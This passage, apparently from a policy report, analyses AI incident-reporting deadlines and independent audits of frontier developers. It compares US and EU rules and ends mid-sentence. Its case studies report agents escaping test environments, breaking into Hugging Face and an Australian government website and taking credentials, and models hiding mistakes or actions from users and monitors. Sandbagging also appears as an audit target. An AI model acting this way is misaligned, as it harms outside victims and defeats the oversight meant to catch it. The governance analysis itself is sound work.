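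Starting the reporting deadline earlier could have made a much bigger difference. If agents reaching the internet without permission had been reportable in May, even a 15-day deadline would have expired a month before the attack. A regulator could then have asked OpenAI how it was containing its agents. Counting from July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have expired three days before the attack, and a 15-day deadline a week after it ended.

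An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. The staff who handled the June 27 alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it worth reporting. An official who received a report would also have needed to see a danger that OpenAI's specialists had missed. Still, having to explain the episode to an outsider might have brought it to senior managers' attention. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July.

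The Medicare case is the clearest example of where a reporting deadline would have helped. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 28 days, a 72-hour deadline by 26, and California's ordinary 15-day deadline by 14, roughly halving the reporting delay. None of these deadlines would have shortened the time before OpenAI found the intrusion.

However, an American reporting law would not necessarily have helped Australia. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those with whom California can share a report, and it does not require developers to notify victims. OpenAI could have filed a complete and accurate report with California on August 13 without Services Australia learning of the incident. Requiring developers to notify affected organizations directly would address this.

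For Anthropic's three breaches and the Meta and Google incidents, the calculation has to start from the date of the public announcement. This table gives the earliest discovery date that would have made each announcement timely, assuming the company had not already told an authority.

| Public announcement | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 30 | July 29 | July 27 | July 15 |
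| Meta, August 5 | August 4 | August 2 | July 21 |
| Google, about September 19 | September 18 | September 16 | September 4 |

If Anthropic discovered its breaches on July 20, for example, its announcement would have met a 15-day deadline but missed one of 72 hours.

The wiki incident can't be dated closely enough to calculate the exact delay before disclosure. But OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks without disclosing it, so a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline would have forced an earlier report if the incident had been reportable.

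### What companies promised voluntarily

OpenAI already had written procedures for incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to investigate possible safety incidents, determine whether it must report them, and file any reports within the legal deadlines. The company also says it will consider whether to contact others when no law requires it, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's staff therefore had no deadline under the framework in the Medicare case, where the law probably did not require OpenAI to contact anyone.

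The company added a public commitment after the criticism over the wiki. On September 16 it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers unexpected or concerning behavior even when it causes no security breach. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times:

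| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose with little further work | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, for example because it affects outsiders | None |

The most serious incidents therefore have no target date. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into the third group, and the Medicare intrusion probably would have too, because it affected another organization. A complicated case justifies giving investigators more time before they publish a full account, but it doesn't justify leaving the people affected uninformed. A separate deadline for a short first notice would avoid that. Kwon's promise to notify them immediately partly addresses the problem, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can change it at any time.

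Developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help a developer find out whether its own agents are prone to a failure that a competitor has seen. But the information circulates among members, so sharing it doesn't inform the public and can't replace a notice to a hospital or a government agency.

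Anyone can read public incident databases, but they depend largely on what companies and journalists have already revealed. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare intrusion as incident 1707 and dates it to June 18. A researcher who searched the database in August would have found nothing about it, because the public did not hear of the intrusion until late September. The database is useful for comparing known incidents, but its dates can mislead readers about when the public learned of them.

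### What companies published without being required to

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It includes a day-by-day account, technical details of the flaws OpenAI's agents exploited, and a plan for preventing another attack. A paragraph would have been enough for an incident report under SB 53. At OpenAI's request, METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior.

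The report includes facts that embarrass OpenAI. Without it, the public might not know that the company's staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert, or that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in May. Other developers can also use the technical details to check their own systems, which they could not have done if the report had gone confidentially to a government office.

Hugging Face's contribution was at least as important. It announced the break-in five days before OpenAI commented publicly, and its own investigation helped OpenAI establish who was responsible. It then published a detailed technical timeline almost a month before OpenAI's full report. A reporting law that covered only developers would miss this kind of evidence, since victims sometimes detect an attack first.

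OpenAI disclosed more incidents after later searches, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, which AI models running on around 7,000 specialized processors helped review. Part of the cost came from searching old records for incidents the company had missed when they happened. A smaller developer could not easily afford such a search, although it would presumably have far fewer records.

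The six reports that OpenAI released with its September framework contain much less about consequences. The cases include models hiding mistakes from users and uploading files to public websites without permission. The oldest incident dates from October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported, and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one publication.

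These reports can't show how often models misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. The company acknowledged this and said the six did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers. Researchers could use the reports to study how a particular failure happened, but to find out whether such failures were becoming more common, they would need a count of all of them, which OpenAI has not promised to publish.

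## The arguments for and against a 24-hour deadline

A 24-hour deadline for every critical safety incident would go further than the American laws and bills described so far, which reserve their fastest deadlines for imminent danger. Its supporters want officials to hear of a failure while there is still time to contain it. The sponsor of one federal reporting bill called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. The argument has four premises:

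1. Some AI incidents spread or recur within days.
2. An authority or another company could limit the harm if it heard early.
3. Developers have reasons to delay telling anyone.
4. A short, fixed deadline overcomes those reasons at an acceptable cost.

If the premises hold, lawmakers should require early reports. But New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have already chosen 72 hours, so supporters of a general 24-hour rule also have to show that getting reports two days sooner matters.

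### Reporting deadlines in other industries

Cybersecurity and data protection laws offer close precedents, because they also make companies report events that they may not yet understand.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Operators of essential and important services, including cloud and data center companies | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a final report a month later | In force through national laws |
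| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a final report later | Reporting duty began on September 11, 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | Organizations that handle personal data | 72 hours | In force; EU governments want to extend the deadline to 96 hours |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule (US) | Publicly traded companies | Four business days after finding an incident material | In force |
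| Defense contracting rules (US) | Cleared defense contractors | 72 hours | In force |
| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Not in force; the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 |

NIS2 divides the report into stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a company sends an early warning to its national cyber response team or regulator. The company only has to indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file name or network address that help others find the same attack. The final report covers the likely root cause and the remedies. An incident counts as significant if it "is capable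 of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage, so companies can't wait for the harm to happen before reporting.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines to products from baby monitors to smartphone apps. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* puts the deadline for the final report at one month for a severe incident and, for a software flaw that attackers are already using, 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The duty to report does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

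The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would create a much larger system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

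CIRCIA reserves its 24-hour deadline for ransom payments, which makes sense because a company knows when it paid without having to investigate. The 72-hour deadline for other incidents starts when a company reasonably believes one has occurred, as under the FRONTIER Act.

EU governments are trying to relax the GDPR. On October 21 they agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. Organizations would have 96 hours to report a breach of personal data and would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for individuals, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change is not yet law. A 96-hour deadline for these breaches is compatible with the EU's shorter deadlines for cyberattacks, because officials can use an early warning to protect an attacker's next target but can seldom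 retrieve personal data that has already leaked.

The EU rules show that lawmakers consider a 24-hour warning workable, but not that companies meet the deadline or that early warnings reduce harm. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is less than three months old, and CIRCIA's hasn't started. NIS2 should eventually provide better data, since national authorities must send anonymized figures every three months to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

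Even good figures on reporting would be hard to interpret, because companies may report their worst incidents fastest. Incidents reported early would then do more damage on average, even if the warnings helped. A better test would compare similar incidents before and after a deadline took effect. For now, the case for a 24-hour deadline depends mostly on reasoning about what could happen in the first three days of an AI incident.

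### How fast incidents spread and recur

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. If OpenAI had discovered it on the first day, a 24-hour deadline would have required a report by July 12, during the attack, while a 72-hour deadline would have required one by July 14, after it ended.

A skeptic could reply that if OpenAI had discovered the attack on July 11, it would have stopped its agents. This is a good objection for any incident that depends on the developer's own computers, because the developer can end it faster than an official could, and the report is mainly useful for the cleanup.

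But some incidents continue after the developer has acted. If thieves copy a model's weights, shutting down the original doesn't affect the copy. An agent may also have copied passwords or left software on somebody else's server, where other attackers can find it. In these cases an extra two days could matter a great deal, because the developer no longer controls what happens.

Incidents can also recur. The attack on Hugging Face began six days after OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained control of an internal server. An official who knew about the server could have asked OpenAI to pause its hacking tests, but a report within 72 hours would have been early enough for that.

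The Medicare case also supports a deadline without showing that it has to be 24 hours. At least 34 days passed between OpenAI documenting the intrusion and Services Australia confirming the weakness in its website. During that time, anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have used it. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of that exposure, and a 24-hour deadline two more days of it.

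No well-documented incident from 2026 clearly shows that a report on the first day instead of the third would have prevented serious harm, but future incidents may be different. In the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. This creates a dilemma for lawmakers, they write, because acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Reporting rules are a relatively safe way to act early because they produce evidence about whether stronger rules are needed. That is a good reason to require reports, but a weaker reason to require them within a day.

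### What outsiders could do with an early warning

The EU's 24-hour warning is meant to help the company as well as the government. According to the directive's preamble, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, quick reports can limit the spread of an incident and let companies seek help. The national response team or regulator must answer without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours of receiving the warning. It gives initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. It can also alert other affected countries and, after consulting the company, inform the public.

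Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for officials to read a report. A developer that files on Saturday might hear nothing until Monday, and by then a 24-hour deadline has lost most of its advantage over a 72-hour one.

Critics of a short deadline also point out that officials understand an AI model less well than its developer does. But officials may know things the developer doesn't, such as whether another company has reported the same failure or which hospitals use the affected software. They can also reach people who would ignore a stranger's email. Services Australia might have acted sooner on a call from Australia's cyber agency than on a message in a public inbox.

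How much outsiders can do depends on the type of incident:

| Incident | What outsiders could do in the first three days |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's server | The owner can replace passwords, close the weakness and check for copied files |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Police can pursue the thieves, and hosting companies can look for the copy and take it down |
| An agent uses a flaw in widely used software | The software's maker can prepare a fix, and other users can disconnect exposed systems |
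| A model hides its actions from a monitor inside the company | Very little; other developers can check their own models, but this takes longer |

In the first three of these cases, outsiders can use the kind of technical traces that cyber response teams already exchange. Hugging Face, for example, found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Deception inside a company may leave no trace that anyone else can search for, because it could result from how the developer trained that particular model.

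*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), describes broader uses for reports. Developers could learn from one another's failures and revise their safety frameworks, and policymakers could set better priorities. If a report revealed a new biological or cyber capability, government specialists could propose further tests of the model. Most of these benefits would be nearly as large if the report arrived on the third day, so they support a duty to report near misses and dangerous capabilities more than they support a 24-hour deadline.

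Kolt and colleagues also say that the government bodies receiving reports need secure systems, technical competence, the authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Governments would need considerable time and talent to build these capacities. If a legislature imposed a 24-hour deadline before its agency had them, companies would have to hurry and the public would benefit little.

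The same proposal recommends sharing reports only with developers that contribute information. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it's a poor rule for emergencies. If a flaw lets agents escape from a common type of test environment, a developer that contributes nothing still needs to know, because its agents could harm someone else. Officials could send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve the detailed lessons for contributors.

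The victim of an incident can often do the most with an early warning, but a report to a government office may not reach them. NIS2 requires a company to tell customers who may be affected by a significant threat what they can do about it. An AI law would need to cover more than customers, because an escaped agent can break into systems whose owners have never dealt with the developer. When the victim is known, requiring the developer to notify them within 24 hours would probably prevent more harm than requiring it to notify an agency.

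### Why developers delay

A developer that reveals an incident risks bad publicity, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. If nobody else has noticed the incident, the developer can avoid them for a while by staying quiet. Delay can also be innocent, as when engineers want to finish investigating, lawyers disagree about whether an event is reportable, or other emergencies take priority. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

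OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack seems to count against this premise, since it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and no law is known to have required that. But OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was close to identifying the source. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. Two cases from one company can't establish a rule, but they fit what one would expect if developers delay most when outsiders are least likely to find out.

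A legal duty to report matters most for incidents that are not already becoming public. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents, according to CSIS. Under such a rule, officials would hear promptly about incidents that were already becoming public, but late or never about the rest.

A legislature can also directly weaken companies' reasons for delay. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not increase a company's liability, though the company remains liable for the incident itself. This protection is narrower than the one in Moran's bill, which would keep a report out of court, and it leaves regulators free to use what they learn. Such protection would also help under a 72-hour deadline, so it complements a short deadline and, for some companies, might be more effective than one.

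### Whether a deadline would change their behavior

A fixed deadline gives a company's staff a clear answer when they disagree about when to report. An engineer who wants to report no longer has to persuade a cautious executive that the facts are complete enough, because the law requires a report anyway. This effect doesn't depend on large fines, so it should work even for developers that could easily afford the penalties in the American laws and bills.

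If the 24-hour clock starts when a developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its systems poorly can delay the deadline and may avoid it entirely. A shorter deadline could give companies more reason to avoid looking for incidents, since each discovery would create an immediate legal duty.

European guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act addresses part of this problem. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the clock starts once a manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. The manufacturer may make an initial assessment first but must do so as soon as possible. It can learn of the event from a customer's complaint, a government warning or its own monitoring, among other sources. A company therefore can't put off the deadline by leaving a credible complaint unread for weeks. But it would still have no deadline if nobody alerted it and its monitoring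 was too weak to detect the event.

A "should have known" standard would cover that company too, but starting the 24 hours when the company should have known would create a different problem. Suppose an agent escapes on March 1. A company with adequate monitoring would have noticed on March 2, but the developer doesn't find out until April 10. Its report was due on March 3, so it is already 38 days late when it learns of the escape. Reporting the incident would prove that the developer had broken the law, which would give it a new reason to keep quiet.

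Lawmakers can avoid this by treating monitoring and reporting as separate duties. The 24 or 72 hours would start when the developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred. A developer with inadequate monitoring would face a separate penalty. That penalty would be lower if the developer reported the incident promptly after finding out, so that it would still have a reason to look for incidents.

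### Mistakes, distraction and too many reports

The most common worry about a 24-hour deadline is that early facts are often wrong, so an official might warn the wrong company or take a product offline unnecessarily. The staged reports in NIS2 are a good answer because the first one contains so few claims. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, tells companies that they can send this first report before they can define the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant.

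Taking longer to report doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia, and its notice still didn't mention the credentials its model had retrieved. If the same notice had arrived within a day, marked as provisional, Services Australia would have had a reason to check for itself.

A short deadline can also take staff away from responding to the incident. Under the NIS2 preamble, governments should ensure that neither the 24-hour warning nor the 72-hour notification diverts resources from that work, but the preamble includes no method for doing this. A form that needs only a few sentences is a minor burden, though a warning may prompt calls from several agencies, each with its own questions. Officials could limit this by naming one person to speak to the company and waiting until the fuller report to ask questions that don't affect the emergency.

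Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* draws on experience with other federal cybersecurity rules and concludes that reporting is least disruptive when companies build it into their existing response plans well before an incident. This advice suits the largest AI developers, which have such plans. Reporting would be more disruptive for a start-up that has just trained its first frontier model, because the engineer who understands the failure may also have to explain it.

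The third drawback is that the agency could receive so many minor reports that it overlooks a serious one. This risk is fairly low because there are few frontier AI developers. If eight companies, the upper end of Brookings' estimate for SB 53, each filed a report every day, the agency would receive 2,920 a year. Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, CISA would receive more than that if one in a hundred covered organizations filed just one report a year.

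Eight reports a day would still be too many for a small office to investigate properly, and most would probably concern harmless events. The sensible remedy is to sort incidents by severity. NIS2 requires reports only of significant incidents, accepts voluntary reports of near misses, and lets authorities deal with the mandatory reports first. The EU governments' proposal to limit GDPR reports to high-risk breaches follows the same reasoning. It suggests that these governments consider many current reports unnecessary, but it doesn't measure over-reporting.

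These remedies partly conflict. An agency that encourages companies to send a warning whenever they are unsure, as Luxembourg does, will receive more false alarms, but if it accepts only reports of confirmed serious incidents, companies will spend the first day confirming them. With only a handful of AI developers, false alarms are probably the smaller problem, provided that a company can withdraw a warning with a short message.

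### Sensitive details

An early report may describe a weakness that still exists. If attackers broke into the agency's database, they could learn how to steal a model's weights or get an agent out of its test environment. The EU accepts a similar risk under the Cyber Resilience Act, which can require manufacturers to report a flaw before a fix is available. The Act limits the danger by requiring these reports only when attackers are already using the flaw.

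A report on an AI incident may reveal a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about, such as the route an agent found out of its test environment. But officials don't need a technical description on the first day to warn a victim or judge whether lives are at risk. The developer could state that an agent escaped, which systems it reached and whether it is still active, and explain the method later through a more secure channel. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't avoid the risk of exposure, because a fuller report on the third day is likely to contain more sensitive information than a brief warning on the first.

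### Overlapping deadlines

A large developer may have to report one event to several authorities. Suppose a publicly traded developer confirms at 09:00 on a Saturday that thieves have copied a frontier model's weights and disrupted its cloud service. Assume that every rule in this table is in force and covers both the company and the event.

| Rule | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | National cyber response team or regulator | Sunday, 09:00 |
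| NIS2, notification | National cyber response team or regulator | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Thursday, 09:00 |
| SEC rule, if the company finds the incident material on Monday | The SEC and investors | Friday |

Three of the six reports are due at the same minute on Tuesday, and much of their content would be the same. A shared form would save the developer a lot of work. The SEC disclosure would still need separate drafting, because it has to cover the likely effect on the company's finances.

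The objection that a 24-hour AI rule would add another deadline is weaker for developers covered by NIS2. They already have to send a warning within 24 hours, and they could send much the same text to an American authority. Developers outside NIS2 would face an additional deadline. A 72-hour deadline would fit American practice better, since CIRCIA and the defense contracting rules use it. California's vetoed SB 1047 had also set 72 hours, according to CSIS.

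Governments are trying to reduce duplicate reporting. CIRCIA's proposed exception would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Congress could do the same for AI by letting one report satisfy the requirements of both CISA and the Under Secretary.

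The European Commission proposed a single point for reporting incidents across the EU, but member governments prefer one in each country, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. American states may be equally reluctant to give up direct reports. They could keep receiving these reports but adopt a common form, which a developer would fill in once and send to every authority. The developer would still have to work out which laws cover the incident, because a shared form doesn't reconcile their definitions.

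### Three designs compared

Lawmakers could set a 24-hour deadline for reporting every critical safety incident, a 24-hour deadline only for incidents that pose an imminent danger to life, or a 72-hour deadline for every incident. The middle column of the table is based on a 72-hour deadline for all other incidents, as in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act.

| Ground for comparison | 24 hours for everything | 24 hours only for imminent danger | 72 hours for everything |
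|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that spread quickly | Officials hear within a day | Officials hear within a day only if a person is in danger | Officials may hear after the harm has happened |
| Room for delay | Least | A company can dispute whether the danger is imminent | Up to three days, even in an emergency |
| Accuracy of the first report | Lowest | Low in emergencies, higher otherwise | Highest |
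| Distraction for responders | Every incident interrupts the first day | Only emergencies do | Least |
| Work for the agency | Officials must find the urgent reports among the rest | Urgent reports arrive separately | Nothing marks a report as urgent |
| Fit with other rules | Matches the EU's early warnings | Matches Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | Matches the main deadline in CIRCIA |

A 72-hour deadline is too slow when someone is in danger, even though using it for every incident would be the easiest rule to follow. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts. The term covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped models. An evaluator who identified such a risk on Friday evening could legally wait until Monday evening to report it, while a 24-hour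 deadline would require the report by Saturday evening. It's hard to see what the evaluator would do with the extra two days that would justify the danger.

A 24-hour deadline for all incidents avoids that problem, and companies don't have to argue about whether a danger is imminent. But it treats very different incidents the same way. When a model hides some of its actions during ordinary work inside the company, for example, outsiders can do little in the first three days, and the developer needs that time to find out what happened. A report on the first day would be less accurate than one on the third and probably no more useful.

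Limiting the 24-hour deadline to imminent danger is the best of these three designs, because it requires fast reports when delay could lead to a death and allows more time for other incidents. However, it leaves out incidents that can worsen quickly without threatening anyone in particular. If thieves copy a model's weights, or an agent leaves working passwords on another company's server, nobody may be in imminent danger on the first day, yet that could be the best time to find the copy or the passwords.

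A better rule would also apply the 24-hour deadline to any incident that is continuing outside the developer's control. It would cover stolen weights, agents still active on other people's systems, and victims who remain exposed because they don't yet know of a break-in. It would not cover an agent that engineers stopped before it reached anyone else's system, or deception that stayed inside the company. NIS2 already gives trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures, less time than other businesses for a similar reason: many other organizations rely on their services. They must file their full notification within 24 hours if an incident affects those services.

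This test requires a judgment on the first day, when the developer may not know whether an incident has ended. A company that is still unsure after 24 hours should have to send the short warning, and it should face no penalty if the incident turns out to be minor. Without that default, the developers that understand their own systems least would have the most time to report.

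## What an independent audit involves and what the laws and bills require

An independent audit lets an outsider look for problems that a developer missed or left out of its incident reports. The auditor checks the developer's records, systems and claims against a stated standard, then issues a conclusion that other people can rely on. Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

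*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines an audit more strictly. An auditor uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing a model or the company that runs it. Under this definition, a professor who criticizes a company's published safety framework without such access isn't auditing the company, even if she is independent of it.

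People often use "audit" loosely for other kinds of checking:

- **Capability evaluation.** Testers measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The result doesn't show whether the company acted on it.
- **Adversarial testing.** Testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. If they succeed, they have found a weakness, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.
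- **Certification.** An outside body declares that a product or company meets a standard. It may base this on an audit, but the certificate can become misleading once the company changes the product.
- **Embedded evaluation.** An outsider works inside the company for an extended period and sees decisions as staff make them. This becomes an audit only if the evaluator checks the company against a standard and reports a conclusion.

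An auditor can use test results as evidence. If a capability evaluation shows that a model can help build a biological weapon, the auditor would check whether the company did what it had promised to do in that case.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model with 200 questions on biological weapons, and to add stronger filters if the model answers more than 60% correctly. The next model scores 55%, and the developer releases it with the ordinary filters.

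An auditor who asks whether the company followed its framework will find that it did. To confirm this, the auditor needs the dated test results and the record of the release decision, and should interview the staff who ran the test. The auditor must also verify that the company released to the public the same model that scored 55%.

A company can comply fully with an inadequate framework, and judging adequacy takes more work than checking compliance. The 60% threshold may be too high, or the questions may cover textbook biology and leave out the practical steps that most novices fail at. The auditor needs to see the questions and the reasoning behind the threshold, and to run other tests with the filters switched off.

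An auditor can also assess whether the actual risk is acceptably low, which depends on much more than the released model. Employees might be using an internal version that scores 75% and has no filters, or the company might store its model weights where thieves could copy them. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, because tests can't determine that.

| Question | Models | Documents | Logs | Staff |
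|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Enough access to confirm that it tested the model it released | The framework, test results and release decisions | Records of when tests ran | People who ran the tests or approved the release |
| Is the framework adequate? | Ability to run new tests with safeguards on and off | Test designs and the reasons for each threshold | Past incidents and near misses | Safety and security specialists |
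| Is the actual risk acceptably low? | Every significant model, including internal ones | Security plans, training records and computing budgets | Continuing records of use and access | Anyone with relevant knowledge, including critics of management |

An auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. The auditor may approve a flagship model without seeing a riskier version that the company made for one customer. The company may connect the model to a new tool after the audit, making the conclusion out of date within days. Systems that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined. An auditor can also learn little about how the company guards its model weights from finding that its public service is well protected.

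They therefore recommend auditing the whole company, including its management and computing hardware. Hardware records can reveal activity that documents omit. If a company can't explain what a large block of its computing power was used for, it may not understand its own operations or may be hiding a training run.

Their proposal also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws do, including harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers.

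### AVERI's four assurance levels

AVERI's paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit's conclusions. An auditor who spends three weeks reading material the company supplied has weaker grounds for a conclusion than one who spends a year checking that material against the company's own systems, even if both ask the same question.

The levels depend partly on access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

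| Level | Time | Access and work | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; the auditor can switch some filters off, runs private tests and interviews key staff | Possible; auditors had completed early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company; the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and protection of trade secrets |
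| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, more continuous monitoring and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Verification that could detect a company actively trying to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor would also investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and check that the audited model matches the one in use.

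Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A customer who reads a company's statement that "independent auditors reviewed our safety practices" may assume the auditors ruled out deception, when the auditors may have relied on managers' written statements. The paper describes a similar misunderstanding in financial auditing, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud.

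The audit provisions of the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act don't use these levels, so two companies could meet the same legal duty with audits of very different depth. A reader would have to work out the difference from the description of methods in each report.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. That section covers the frontier AI framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

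The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
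- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and information the auditor used
- the lead auditor's signature

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of this report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins explain.

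The audit mainly checks whether a company followed its framework. An auditor can recommend ways to improve compliance, but the Act doesn't require an opinion on whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. In the biological weapons example, the developer would pass even if its 60% threshold was far too high.

The required audit also does not cover incident reporting, because that is in a different section of the Act. The auditor would have to check whether the company followed its published procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, but not whether it filed every report required by the state. Even a full check might find few reportable incidents, since the Act, like SB 53, counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. Adding the reporting section to the audit would be a simple improvement, because the auditor will already be reviewing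 many of the same records.

The access clause entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't mention staff or systems. A court might read "materials" broadly, but a company could argue that the law doesn't require it to let the auditor interview an engineer or test a model. An audit without either would fall short of AAL-1. The company can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

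The first public audit reports might not appear until 2029. The Act requires large developers to retain an auditor annually from January 1, 2028, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30-day publication period starts only when the company receives the report. Developers must have their frameworks in place from the same date, so an auditor hired that day would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

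Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the delay as time for developers to build compliance programs and combine them with those for California and New York. Auditors also need the time, because the Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and, according to Brundage and colleagues, standards for AI assessments were still at an early stage in December 2025.

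### The federal proposals

The June discussion draft would have gone further than Illinois by asking auditors to judge whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one to make that judgment and check the developer's compliance. Audits would reportedly have taken place twice a year, although the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no frequency.

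The sponsors split this job in two when they wrote the FRONTIER Act in July:

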